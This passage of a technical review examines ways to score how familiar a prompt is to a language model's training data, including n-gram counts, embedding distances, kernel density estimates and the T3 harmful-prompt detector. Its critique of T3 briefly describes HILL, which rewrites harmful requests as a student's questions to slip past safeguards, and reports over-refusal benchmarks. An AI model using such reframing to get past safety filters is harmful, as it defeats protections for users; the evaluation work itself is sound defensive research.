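
Another option is the length of the longest match, which tends to rise with the length of the prompt because a longer prompt has more places for a match to start. It also treats eight very common words like eight rare ones. OLMoTrace had this second problem when it ranked matching passages by length. It switched to multiplying the corpus frequencies of all the tokens in a passage and keeping the passages with the smallest products, which favours passages that are long, contain rare tokens, or both. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of answers whose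 top document was relevant rose from 57% to 64%, a difference of about seven answers out of 98.

Averaging the counts uses more of the information. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built a suffix array for RedPajama and computed

S_raw = (sum of the counts of all n-grams in the prompt) / (number of n-grams)

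Their example is "Published on Feb 21, 1848, which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto?" They list counts for five of its 3-grams in each part of RedPajama. Added up over the parts, the counts are:

| 3-gram | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "Published on Feb" | 12,812 |
| " on Feb 21" | 28,923 |
| " 21, 1848" | 4,649 |
| " for the Communist" | 56,306 |
| " Manifesto" | 1,616,091 |

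" Manifesto" is one word, but it counts as a 3-gram because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into "Man", "if" and "esto". It accounts for 94% of the occurrences in the table. The average of the five counts is 343,756, about 74 times the count for the date. If the date had never occurred in the corpus, the average would still be 342,826. A threshold on the average could hardly separate the real question from one with a date the model had never seen.

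Taking the lowest count instead of the average would reveal the missing date, but then one odd spelling can make a whole prompt look unfamiliar. A compromise is to average the logarithms of the counts and convert the result back, which gives about 43,600 for the real question. The result falls to about 8,000 when the date is missing, with one added to each count because zero has no logarithm. QuCo-RAG, by Min and colleagues, averages the counts of the names in a question but takes the lowest count among the pairs of names in an answer, because a single unsupported claim is enough to make the answer suspect.

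Zhang and colleagues also compute a score that resembles the log-probability from a language model but uses only counts. It asks how often the first n − 1 tokens of each n-gram, its prefix, are followed by the n-gram's last token:

S_ng = average over all n-grams of log[(count of the n-gram + ε) / (count of its prefix + ε)]

The constant ε is 0.00000001, and it prevents a count of zero from producing the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. Its effect on the score is easiest to see with invented counts:

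| Count of the prefix | Count of the n-gram | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −6.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −25.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for an n-gram that never occurs is 18.4 points larger than for one that occurs once, and this gap is due entirely to the choice of ε. Because ε is so small, the score depends largely on how many n-grams are missing from the corpus even though their prefixes are present.

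The bottom row shows a more serious problem. When the prefix is missing too, the fraction is ε/ε, which is 1, and its logarithm is 0. This is the highest contribution possible, because an n-gram can't occur more often than its own prefix. A prompt whose prefixes were all missing from the corpus would therefore get the same score as perfectly predictable text. Zhang and colleagues report that 5-grams tended to do worse than 3-grams or 4-grams, which they attribute to 5-grams often being absent from the corpus. This flaw in the formula may also have contributed. Infini-gram's backoff avoids the flaw by shortening the prefix until it has a match.

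In their tests, scores based on counts were only weak predictors of wrong answers when used alone.

### Where exact matching goes wrong

Small changes in wording can change a count by a factor of more than 100. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times but "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, and "importance of the machine learning" 103 times but "importance of machine learning" 12,662 times. The extra "the" is a common slip for people writing in a second language, and a language model would probably treat the phrase the same way with or without it.

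Exact-string search usually misses real paraphrases, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with reworded test problems. Searching for shorter runs of words finds more paraphrases but also more coincidental matches. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) measured this using Passim, a program that detects reused text, to search for quotations from the Latin Bible in *De Trinitate*, a theological treatise. With Passim's default setting of 25-word runs, 99% of the matches were correct, but the program found only 6% of the quotations. The best of the many settings the researchers then tried used 5-word runs and accepted shorter passages. It found 44% of the quotations, but half of its matches were wrong.

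A programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the original source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but it did worse on pieces of more than 15 tokens, where it fell far behind a rival method. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that also appear in many other files, so the true source no longer ranks first.

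Researchers have found ways to reduce this problem. Min and colleagues searched for names and ignored the words connecting them, because names vary less than phrases such as "employed by" and "worked at". Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o list key phrases from each question and reworded versions of them, then searched for each with different capitalization and spacing.

Exact search is even worse at finding translations. The French version of the France–Brazil question shares almost nothing with the English one except the word "France". Searching for the French version measures how common the question is in French, but the model may have learned the answer from English pages. A low count in one language is therefore poor evidence that the facts are missing from the corpus.

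Counts also depend on the tokenizer, so Liu and colleagues had to build three versions of their infini-gram index for models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that kept "Manifesto" whole would produce different 3-grams from the same question, and their counts could not be compared directly with those in the table. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing raw text, but its searches are still case-sensitive.

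Some matches are genuine but uninformative. "Published on Feb" occurs 12,812 times in RedPajama, but never in the parts taken from Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of research papers. Most are probably date lines on blogs and news pages, which have nothing to do with political pamphlets. To limit such matches, Zhang and colleagues tried dropping n-grams in which more than 66% of the tokens are very common words such as "the". That rule would remove the 3-gram " for the Communist", arguably the most relevant of the five.

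A string can also occur with a different meaning. " 21, 1848" matches the 21st of any month in that year. Xu and colleagues found "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from a test of common sense, in a dialogue where nobody answers it. They estimate that only 1% to 3% of the dirty questions were false matches like this one. Much more often, the corpus contained the real question without the correct answer. This was true of 11% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline and 30% in a web crawl from January 2025. These still count as matches for membership, but they give the model much less help with the answer.

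### Searching for near matches

Approximate matching accepts strings that differ slightly from the query. *SoftMatcha* (2025) represents each word by a vector, so a search for one word also finds words with similar vectors. It was practical for corpora of billions of tokens, but its search time grew with the size of the corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* combines word vectors with a suffix array to search trillions of tokens, and it also finds matches with added or missing words.

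The difficulty is the number of possible variants. If every word in a ten-word query had ten acceptable substitutes, there would be ten billion strings to look up. SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of these lookups by building the variants one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it lists terms similar to "olympics" and keeps only those that occur in the corpus. It extends each of these with terms similar to "gold", checks the corpus again, and then does the same for "medal". Most combinations are eliminated early. With this and two further shortcuts, the number of lookups grew by a factor of 2.3 for each additional token instead of 5.2. Over ten tokens, that is a factor of roughly 4,000 instead of 14 million.

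The similarity between a query and a match depends mainly on the least similar pair of words. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" get 0.62. Added or missing words lower the score, but words such as "the" lower it only a little. On FineWeb-Edu, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 TB including the text, while infini-gram's takes up 9.9 TB without the text.

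Yoneda and colleagues tested how much approximate matching helps with 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They adapted Xu's share-of-strings score to runs of ten tokens and counted a run as found if the corpus contained anything with a similarity of at least 0.6. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and approximate matching added 36. They checked the additions by hand and judged 29 to be correct. Of these, 18 had slightly different wording, for instance by a comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. One benchmark question gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11 and asks for the larger. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

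Whether a problem with changed numbers should count as a match depends on the purpose of the search. A strict membership test should reject it because the text is different. But if the goal is to judge whether the problem is familiar to the model, it should count, because a model that has learned the worked solution only needs to change the numbers.

Still, 29 correct additions to 338 is a small gain. Spiesberger and colleagues found far more reworded duplicates with their embedding search, although they searched a different corpus and defined duplicates more broadly. SoftMatcha 2 compares texts word by word, and its developers acknowledge that it cannot link "U.S." with "United States". It also requires the words to appear in the same order, so it would probably not connect the France–Brazil question with "Is Brazil bigger than France?"

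## Measuring distance to the nearest training passages

Embeddings can match a prompt with passages that put the same thing differently, such as the two versions of the France–Brazil question, but someone has to convert the whole corpus into vectors first. The procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the training corpus into segments, because an embedding model accepts only a limited length of text.
2. Run every segment through the embedding model to get its vector.
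3. Store the vectors in an index designed for finding close vectors quickly.
4. Run the prompt through the same embedding model.
5. Fetch the k segments whose vectors are closest to the prompt's.
6. Combine the k distances into one score.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Some researchers instead scale all vectors to length 1 and use the straight-line distance between them. This ranks neighbours in the same order, because the square of that distance is twice the cosine distance.

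### Turning distances into a score

The simplest score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses it with k = 100 to measure how far a test question q lies from a set D of training questions:

d_k(q, D) = (1/k) × (sum of 1 − cos(q, x) over the k items x in D that are closest to q)

In that work D is a set of questions, but the formula is the same for a pretraining corpus. The choice of k can change which of two prompts looks more familiar, as two invented prompts show:

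| Prompt | Four smallest distances | Nearest only (k = 1) | Average (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Suppose prompt A has one near-copy in the corpus and little else like it, as a village bus timetable might, while prompt B has many related passages but no near-copy. If the score uses only the nearest passage (k = 1), it is close to a test of membership, and A looks more familiar. With a larger k, the score measures how common similar text is, and B looks more familiar.

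### A method from image recognition

The method comes from computer vision. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* to detect photographs that belong to none of a classifier's categories. They take the vector that the classifier computes just before its final decision, scale it to length 1 and measure the distance r_k to the k-th nearest training image. An image counts as out-of-distribution if r_k exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images, which is an advantage because nobody can anticipate every kind.

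Distance can stand in for probability density because the region within r_k of the image contains k of the n training images. The density there is therefore roughly

density ≈ (k/n) / (volume of the region within distance r_k)

Density is lower where the k nearest neighbours are farther away. Flagging large distances therefore applies the formal definition of OOD, p_ID(x) < ε, with an estimate in place of the unknown density.

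Sun and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections. On average, the method mistook 38.5% of them for familiar images, compared with 63.2% for a method that used the same classifier but assumed that each category's vectors form a bell-shaped cloud. The 38.5% average covers a wide range, from 15.6% for pictures of textures to 59.2% for pictures of places.

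Scaling the vectors was essential. Without it, the share of unfamiliar images that passed was 61 percentage points higher, because familiar images tended to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, which put the familiar images far from one another. Other choices mattered much less. The average distance to the k nearest images worked about as well as the distance to the k-th, and searching a random 1% of the training images raised the share that passed only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

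If that last result held for text, the method would need very little compute. I do not expect it to carry over to a web corpus, because both the data and the vectors are too different.

ImageNet has about 1,000 images in each category, so a 1% sample still contains about ten of each. But a web corpus has only a handful of passages on many subjects. If it has five on a subject, a 1% sample misses all five 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues also took their vectors from the classifier under test, which had learned to separate the categories, while vectors for text usually come from a separate model built for search.

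### Kernel density estimates

An average distance treats the k nearest passages alike and ignores everything else. A kernel density estimate (KDE) counts every passage in the corpus and gives closer ones more weight. For a corpus of n passages x, the density at a prompt q is

KDE(q) = (1/n) × (sum of K(x, q) over all n passages)

K is the kernel, a function that equals 1 when x and q coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The common Gaussian kernel is

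K(x, q) = exp(−‖x − q‖² / 2h²)

where ‖x − q‖ is the straight-line distance. The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weight falls. For vectors of length 1, the kernel simplifies to exp(−(1 − cos(x, q)) / h²), which gives these weights:

| Cosine similarity | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 0 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

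With h = 0.1, the KDE in effect counts near-copies, while with h = 1, a passage on an unrelated subject still counts more than a third as much as an exact copy. Karppa, Aumüller and Pagh (2021), in *DEANN*, mention a rule of thumb of setting the bandwidth h to the median distance between a query and its nearest neighbour. They warn that a bandwidth far from this value pushes every density close to 0 or 1.

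Computing a KDE exactly takes one kernel value for every passage in the corpus, which is too slow for billions of passages. Karppa and colleagues compute the contribution of the k nearest passages exactly and estimate the rest from a random sample:

z = (k/n) × z_near + ((n − k)/n) × z_random

Here z_near is the average kernel value over the neighbours and z_random is the average over the random sample. If the search misses some of the true neighbours, the estimate gets noisier but is still right on average, because the random sample is drawn from everything the search didn't return.

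### Planting test questions in the training data

*LMD3* applied this estimate to language models in 2024 and is still the most direct test of whether density in the training data predicts how well a model performs, though the models it tested are now several generations old. In the first of its two main experiments, the researchers added test questions to the training data and checked whether the density estimate reflected the addition.

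The researchers picked 1,000 of the 14,042 MMLU test questions at random and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, reword each one three times, including the answer options. They then finetuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, for two passes over about 100,000 practice questions, to which they had added up to three rewordings of each selected question, with or without an exact copy of the original. This finetuning set was small enough to compute the kernel density estimate (KDE) exactly, but the estimate does not cover the corpus Meta used to pretrain the model.

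Both rewordings and exact copies raised accuracy on the planted questions. Density also predicted accuracy (p < .001). When the data included exact copies, the densities of planted and other questions were clearly separate.

However, exact copies probably account for most of the density's predictive power here, and a string search would also have found those. The researchers used a bandwidth of 0.1, at which a rewording with a similarity of 0.9 adds less than a ten-thousandth as much to the density as an exact copy does. One exact copy among 100,000 questions raises the density by 1/100,000, which, by the relation the researchers fitted, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. This is nearly the same as the effect they found when they left density out and analysed the planted texts directly, where an exact copy multiplied the odds by about 1.9.

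A smaller experiment came closer to testing familiarity. The researchers removed all the practice questions in one broad subject area, between 2,000 and 4,000 of them, and did this separately for four areas. The density around test questions in the missing area fell, as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Removing mathematics seemed to have an unusually large effect on biology. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Llama 2 had presumably read about all these subjects during pretraining, so removing the practice questions may not have made any subject unfamiliar.

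### Density in a pretraining corpus

The other main experiment used Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and the corpus it was pretrained on, the deduplicated Pile. The researchers cut the corpus into about 3.5 billion segments. For each query, they found the 1,000 nearest segments and drew 10,000 others at random from a pool of a million.

At this scale, the neighbours hardly affect the combined estimate. Suppose that z_near is 0.5 and z_random is 0.02, roughly the value for unrelated text at the bandwidth of 0.5 that the researchers used. The neighbours' share of the total is

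(1,000 / 3,500,000,000) × 0.5 ≈ 0.00000014

which is about 140,000 times smaller than the random part. It would even disappear in the sampling noise. If single kernel values vary by about 0.01, the average of 10,000 of them still varies by about 0.0001 from one sample to the next.

A narrower bandwidth would give the neighbours more weight relative to the other segments, but would bring back the earlier problem. Suppose the 1,000 neighbours have a similarity of 0.6 and all other segments have a similarity of 0. The two parts are then equal at a bandwidth of about 0.2. At that bandwidth, a passage with a similarity of 0.6 has a weight of 0.00005, so one exact copy would outweigh all 1,000 neighbours. The researchers kept the wider bandwidth and reported the two parts separately.

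They compared z_near, and also the average distance to the ten nearest segments, with the perplexity Pythia gave each query. For MMLU and OpenOrca they also used the perplexity of the correct response, given the question. The table shows how perplexity changed:

| Text | With higher density nearby | With greater distance to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the corpus | Fell (p < .001) | Rose (p < .001) |
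| OpenOrca questions | Fell (p < .001) | Rose (p = .001) |
| MMLU questions | No relation (p = .95) | Rose (p < .001) |
| Correct MMLU responses | Fell (p = .001) | Rose (p = .002) |
| OpenOrca responses | No significant relation | No significant relation |

In most of these results, text in crowded regions is easier to predict, as expected. But with thousands of queries, even a weak relation can produce a tiny p-value, and the researchers describe the effect of density as small. For MMLU questions, perplexity is only about 0.85 higher when the ten nearest segments are 0.1 farther away.

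The results on the MMLU questions also depend heavily on how the retrieved neighbours are turned into a score. Both scores used the same corpus, embeddings and search, yet one showed no relation with perplexity and the other was reliably related to it. The scores differ in how many neighbours they use and how they weight them, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

This experiment measured perplexity, not whether Pythia answered correctly. *LMD3* cites work by Yauney, Reif and Mimno which found that similarity to the training data did not explain accuracy across benchmarks. The correlations also do not show that the nearby passages made a text easier to predict. Crowded regions of a corpus probably contain a lot of formulaic writing, which might be easy for any language model to predict. Scoring the same queries with a model trained on a different corpus would help to separate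 the two explanations.

### Why closeness to random passages can mislead

For passages from the corpus, the random part gave a noisy result in the opposite direction, with perplexity tending to rise slightly as z_random rose. The researchers found this surprising and suggest that a text close on average to a random collection of others is not especially close to any one text.

Suppose, for example, that half of a corpus is about cooking, with vectors pointing east, and the other half is about law, with vectors pointing north. A recipe pointing east has a similarity of 1 with the cooking half and 0 with the law half, so its average similarity is 0.5. A garbled prompt pointing north-east has a similarity of 0.71 with every passage, so its average is also 0.71. The average therefore makes the garbled prompt look closer to the corpus than the recipe, although the corpus contains nothing like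 it.

The average similarity between a prompt and all passages depends only on the prompt's position relative to the corpus's average vector. With a wide bandwidth, z_random behaves much the same way. A sample of 10,000 out of 3.5 billion segments will rarely include any of a prompt's close neighbours, so z_random gives almost no information about whether they exist.

### Segment length

In *LMD3*, each segment has 50 words and a new one starts every 40 words, so adjacent segments share ten. Any run of up to 11 words, such as the eight-word France–Brazil question, therefore appears whole in at least one segment. Splitting 134 million documents this way produced 3.5 billion segments. The researchers call the segment length somewhat arbitrary and lacked the resources to test others.

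*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) describes an earlier index of the Pile, built to find passages on which to train a model briefly before each test. The index has one vector for each of its 210 million texts. The embedding model cut off any text beyond its length limit, so a search compares a prompt with only the opening of a long document. For example, it would not match a prompt about the areas of France and Brazil to an atlas that gives them on page 200.

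Longer segments reduce the number of vectors but mix more subjects into each one. If a 500-word passage about Brazil mentions the country's area in one sentence, its vector will mostly reflect the other sentences. A sentence's position in the segment also matters a little. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, 2025) took a sentence from each of 9,518 documents, shifted the boundaries of the 512-token segments around it and searched for the sentence each time. The right segment usually came first, but its average rank was about one place worse when the sentence was at the end of the segment. This difference hardly matters when fetching 100 neighbours, but it can change a score that uses only the nearest one.

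Prompts of several pages cause a similar difficulty. They also have to be split into pieces, and someone must then decide whether to average the pieces' scores or use only the score of the least familiar piece.

### The embedding model

Embedding models give different similarity values for the same text, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for another. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured the similarity between each of its prompts and the nearest of 10,000 random training documents, then did the same for sentences from other documents in the corpus as a comparison. In one corpus, these sentences had an average similarity of 0.517 under one embedding model and 0.572 under another. That gap is larger than the difference the paper was trying to measure between specific and generic prompts. Under the first model, specific prompts were closer to the training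 data by 0.021 to 0.043, depending on the corpus. They were also closer under the second model.

It is harder to tell whether an embedding model captures the kind of similarity that matters for training. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this by checking whether texts with nearby vectors also had similar losses (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) during pretraining. It concluded that the qualities that make an embedding good for search may not help it capture this similarity, and recommended specialised embeddings. *LMD3* also tried vectors from inside Llama 2 itself, but found no significant difference in its small finetuning experiments.

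High similarity often reflects a shared subject or format. Spiesberger and colleagues checked how often close matches to programming problems were duplicates in meaning. They found duplicates in 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, but in almost none near the bottom of the top 0.1% of matches. In another test, they trained Olmo 3 on the texts whose vectors were closest to problems from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Most of the close matches they saw were much easier puzzles of the same type. A detector would rate the hard puzzles as familiar because the corpus contains many easy ones.

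Formatting can also shift a vector. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* embedded each question together with its answer options, so the same question had a slightly different vector with four options than with ten.

### The number of neighbours and the size of the corpus

Fetching only the nearest passage is risky because the embedding may not rank the best match first. Of the CodeForces problems that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, 76% had a true duplicate among the closest 100 matches in each dataset, but only 28.4% had one as the closest match. Davydov and colleagues deal with this by fetching 100 segments with a fast search and reordering them with a slower model that compares texts token by token. In over 700 cases, the slower model moved the second-ranked segment to first place.

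The right k also depends on the number of vectors in the index. Karppa and colleagues cite a model in which the average squared distance to the k-th neighbour is

α × (k/n)^β

for constants α and β that depend on the data. Only the ratio of k to n matters in this formula. That fits the result of Sun and colleagues, whose best k fell from 1,000 to 10 when they searched 1% of the images.

The same ratio helps to interpret searches of small samples. The nearest of 10,000 random segments is, on average, about the 350,000th nearest in a corpus of 3.5 billion. Its distance from the prompt can show whether the prompt's general subject is common, but will almost never reveal whether the corpus contains a near-copy or a few hundred passages on the same specific topic.

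The distance to the nearest neighbour also shrinks as a corpus grows. Hardt and Sun found that the average was still falling when their index covered the whole Pile. A cut-off chosen using a sample would therefore classify too many prompts as in-distribution when applied to the full corpus.

As with n-gram matches, one remedy is to compare each score with the scores of held-out text. Hardt and Sun searched the training data for the nearest neighbours of 10,000 passages from the Pile's validation set, and about 4% had a nearly exact match. The rest still tended to be much closer to their nearest neighbours than to one another, so a moderately small distance is normal for new text from the same sources.

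Davydov and colleagues build this comparison into their score for the originality of a model's output. They divide the output's similarity to the corpus by the median similarity of human writing of the same kind and length. A value of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as new human text usually is. The same calculation would work for prompts, but the result depends on the choice of human texts. When they switched to a different set of human answers, two of their models swapped ranks. They also point out that nonsense can have low similarity to the corpus, just as original writing can.

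### Approximate search and cost

Indexes of this size often use approximate search, which checks only the most promising parts of the index and sometimes misses a true neighbour. Karppa and colleagues guarantee that such misses don't bias the KDE, but their guarantee covers only the sum of both parts, not z_near or an average distance, the scores that worked best in *LMD3*. When the search misses a neighbour, a more distant passage takes its place, which can only make the prompt look less familiar than it is. *LMD3* avoided this by using exact search, but ran it on a proprietary system that other researchers can't use.

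Exact search is possible on ordinary hardware if there is enough of it. Hardt and Sun's vectors take up 810 GB, and a search took 1.35 seconds on average with the index split across 180 servers. *Reproducibility Report* (2025), which repeated their work, describes the original set-up as 30 machines with 256 GB of memory each. Its searches took three times as long on more modest equipment. With vectors of the same size, the 3.5 billion segments in *LMD3* would need about 14 TB.

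Computing the vectors takes more computation than searching them. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors to embed 260 GB of text. They did not have the computing resources to embed more than 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. At the same speed, embedding all of it would take up to about 38,000 processor-hours.

Davydov and colleagues embedded the complete pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. This took about 8,000 H100-hours and produced about 20 TB of text segments and index files, which they have released. Once the index existed, analysing the models' answers to a benchmark of several hundred questions took about 1.5 hours on one H100 and 30 hours on CPUs.

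## Comparing prompts with a small reference set

Embedding a large training corpus takes thousands of processor-hours, and many developers don't publish their training data. Some detectors need less computation because they compare prompts with a reference set, a small collection of texts that someone has chosen, such as acceptable requests to a chatbot or questions that a set of documents can answer. The calculations are similar, but they estimate whether a prompt resembles the chosen texts rather than the model's training data.

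A small reference set makes the target much better defined, because people can read the set, remove what doesn't belong and say exactly what "in-distribution" refers to. It also needs little storage, since an index of 40,000 vectors with 1,024 numbers each takes up about 160 MB rather than terabytes.

However, the score no longer depends on the model's training data. The France–Brazil question would be far from a reference set of health questions, although the web has many questions like it. The model can't have been trained on text about a drug approved last week, but a question about that drug would still be close to the reference set.

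### Four measures of typicality

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use a reference set to catch harmful prompts. Their method, T3, starts from about 40,000 prompts that they consider safe, most of them instructions and questions written for AI assistants. It converts each prompt into a vector with each of three embedding models, then calculates four measures in each embedding space.

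The measures depend on circles around the prompts. Each reference prompt's circle reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Each test prompt's circle reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. For a given test prompt:

- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference prompt's circle, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference circles that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
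- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the test prompt's own circle.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside that circle, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the texts lie along a line, with reference prompts at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and test prompts at 3.5, 9 and 10, and k is 1. Every reference circle then has a radius of 1.

| Test prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
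|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt at 3.5 lies inside the circles around 3 and 4, so its density is 2/4. Its own circle reaches to 9, the nearest other test prompt, and contains all four reference prompts. The prompts at 9 and 10 are close to each other, so their circles are small and contain no reference prompts.

T3 computes four measures with each of three embedding models, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It fits an anomaly model to the numbers for safe prompts only, so it needs no harmful examples. One version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. The other uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped distributions. T3 treats a prompt as a potential threat if its 12 numbers are unlikely under the anomaly model.

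A prompt's recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the batch, which is awkward for a detector that judges prompts individually. If the prompt at 10 were missing from the example, the circle around the prompt at 9 would reach back to 3.5 and contain the reference prompt at 4. The coverage of the prompt at 9 would rise from 0 to 1 and its recall from 0 to 0.25, although neither that prompt nor the reference set had changed.

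Most of T3's accuracy depends on these two measures. Ganguly and colleagues report error rates of about 20% to 35% on their main metric when T3 uses only precision and density, which need no batch, and about 1% to 2% when it uses all four measures. A benchmark of offensive posts is probably an easy batch, because the posts resemble one another and so have small circles. Neighbouring prompts would help less in detecting a single offensive message among ordinary requests.

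### What the headline figures mean

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 has a false-positive rate of 2.0% at 95% detection. They compare this with 75.2% for what they call the best baseline, DuoGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. In their results, PolyGuard (53.2%) and Google's Perspective API (51.7%) both have lower rates than DuoGuard, though still much higher than T3's. On another set, Civil Comments, the Perspective API did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

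The paper defines the rate as the share of safe prompts flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. But some of the reported rates seem to be the share of harmful prompts that got through a threshold set to pass 95% of safe ones. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the reported rate is 4.35%, or 2 out of 46. In another with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, it is 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of safe prompts.

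If the same is true of OffensEval, T3 missed 2% of the offensive posts and flagged 5% of the safe prompts. If 1% of all prompts were harmful, about one in six flags would be correct at those rates, compared with about one in three under the stated definition.

T3's low overhead also depends on the sizes of the language model and the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check answers every 20 tokens as the model generated them. Generating answers to 5,000 prompts took 40.29 seconds instead of 38.01, an overhead of 6%. The language model was OPT-125M, which is very small, and the reference set had only 1,000 prompts. A larger model would take longer to generate each answer, so the checks would probably be a smaller share of the total time. A larger reference set would add work.

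That test measured speed, and the accuracy results may not hold at its settings. The paper proves that the expected recall of a safe prompt is k/n, where n is the number of test prompts in the batch. T3 splits its reference set in half to fit the anomaly model, so 1,000 reference prompts would give an n of 500. The live system used batches of 32. Unless the system corrected for batch size, a safe prompt would then have an expected recall about 16 times higher than that of the reference prompts used to fit the anomaly model.

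The choice of embedding model also matters. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger embedding models, the support-vector version's rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. T3 still beat the general OOD methods it was compared with, as they point out, but by a far smaller margin.

### Recognising harm or recognising the source

In the main tests, the safe prompts come from the same datasets as the reference set, and the harmful ones come from other datasets. A detector could therefore do well by recognising a prompt's source. Instructions to an assistant differ from social-media posts in length, punctuation and purpose, whether or not the posts are offensive. The tests lack a comparison with inoffensive posts from the same sites. If T3 also flagged those, it would be detecting social-media posts rather than offensive content.

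The multilingual results have the same gap. On one benchmark, T3's AUROC for harmful prompts was between 0.977 and 0.982 in 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a geometric signature that does not depend on language. They describe the reference prompts as English. Without harmless Japanese prompts from a comparable source, we can't tell from the high Japanese score whether T3 would also flag ordinary Japanese prompts.

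The detector failed when the safe and harmful texts came from the same source. The researchers took pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people marked the better of two answers, and treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because even the chosen answers contain a lot of toxic text and paired answers have a similarity above 0.95. Their explanation is plausible, and a rejected answer may also just be less helpful. But one would expect the same result from a detector that recognized only the source of a text. An appendix also lists hh-rlhf as one of the sources of the main reference set, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this set contains no toxic examples.

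OR-Bench provides better evidence because its harmless and toxic prompts come from the same dataset. It tests over-refusal, the rejection of harmless prompts because they touch on sensitive subjects. For example, one harmless prompt asks for an analysis of stereotypes about Polish people that corrects any inaccuracies. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 on OR-Bench, so it can detect more than which dataset a prompt came from. DuoGuard scored 0.931.

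However, the researchers refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself. The result shows that a reference set can cover borderline requests if someone has already collected thousands of them. An operator worried about over-refusal would want to know how many such requests the general reference set would reject, but the test didn't measure that.

T3 also did well on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. It distinguished 46 of the rewritten requests from ordinary prompts in Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers suggest that the harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. But T3 may be detecting the student framing instead. Testing it on harmless chemistry questions with the same framing would help distinguish between these explanations.

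### Questions that a document collection can answer

Reference sets have a more modest use in retrieval-augmented generation, where the operator wants to know whether a collection of documents can help with a question. In *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a question in-knowledge if some language model would answer it more accurately with passages from the collection than without them. Checking this directly would require trying every model with every selection of passages, which is impossible, so the researchers instead compare a new question with a sample of questions known to be answerable.

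The comparison is a hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that the new question comes from the same distribution as the answerable ones, then asks how surprising its retrieval score would be. The simplest score, t(q), is the similarity between the question q and the closest passage, with its sign flipped so that a higher value means a worse match. With N answerable questions in the sample, the p-value is

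p = 1 − (1 + number of sample questions with a score of at most t(q)) / (1 + N)

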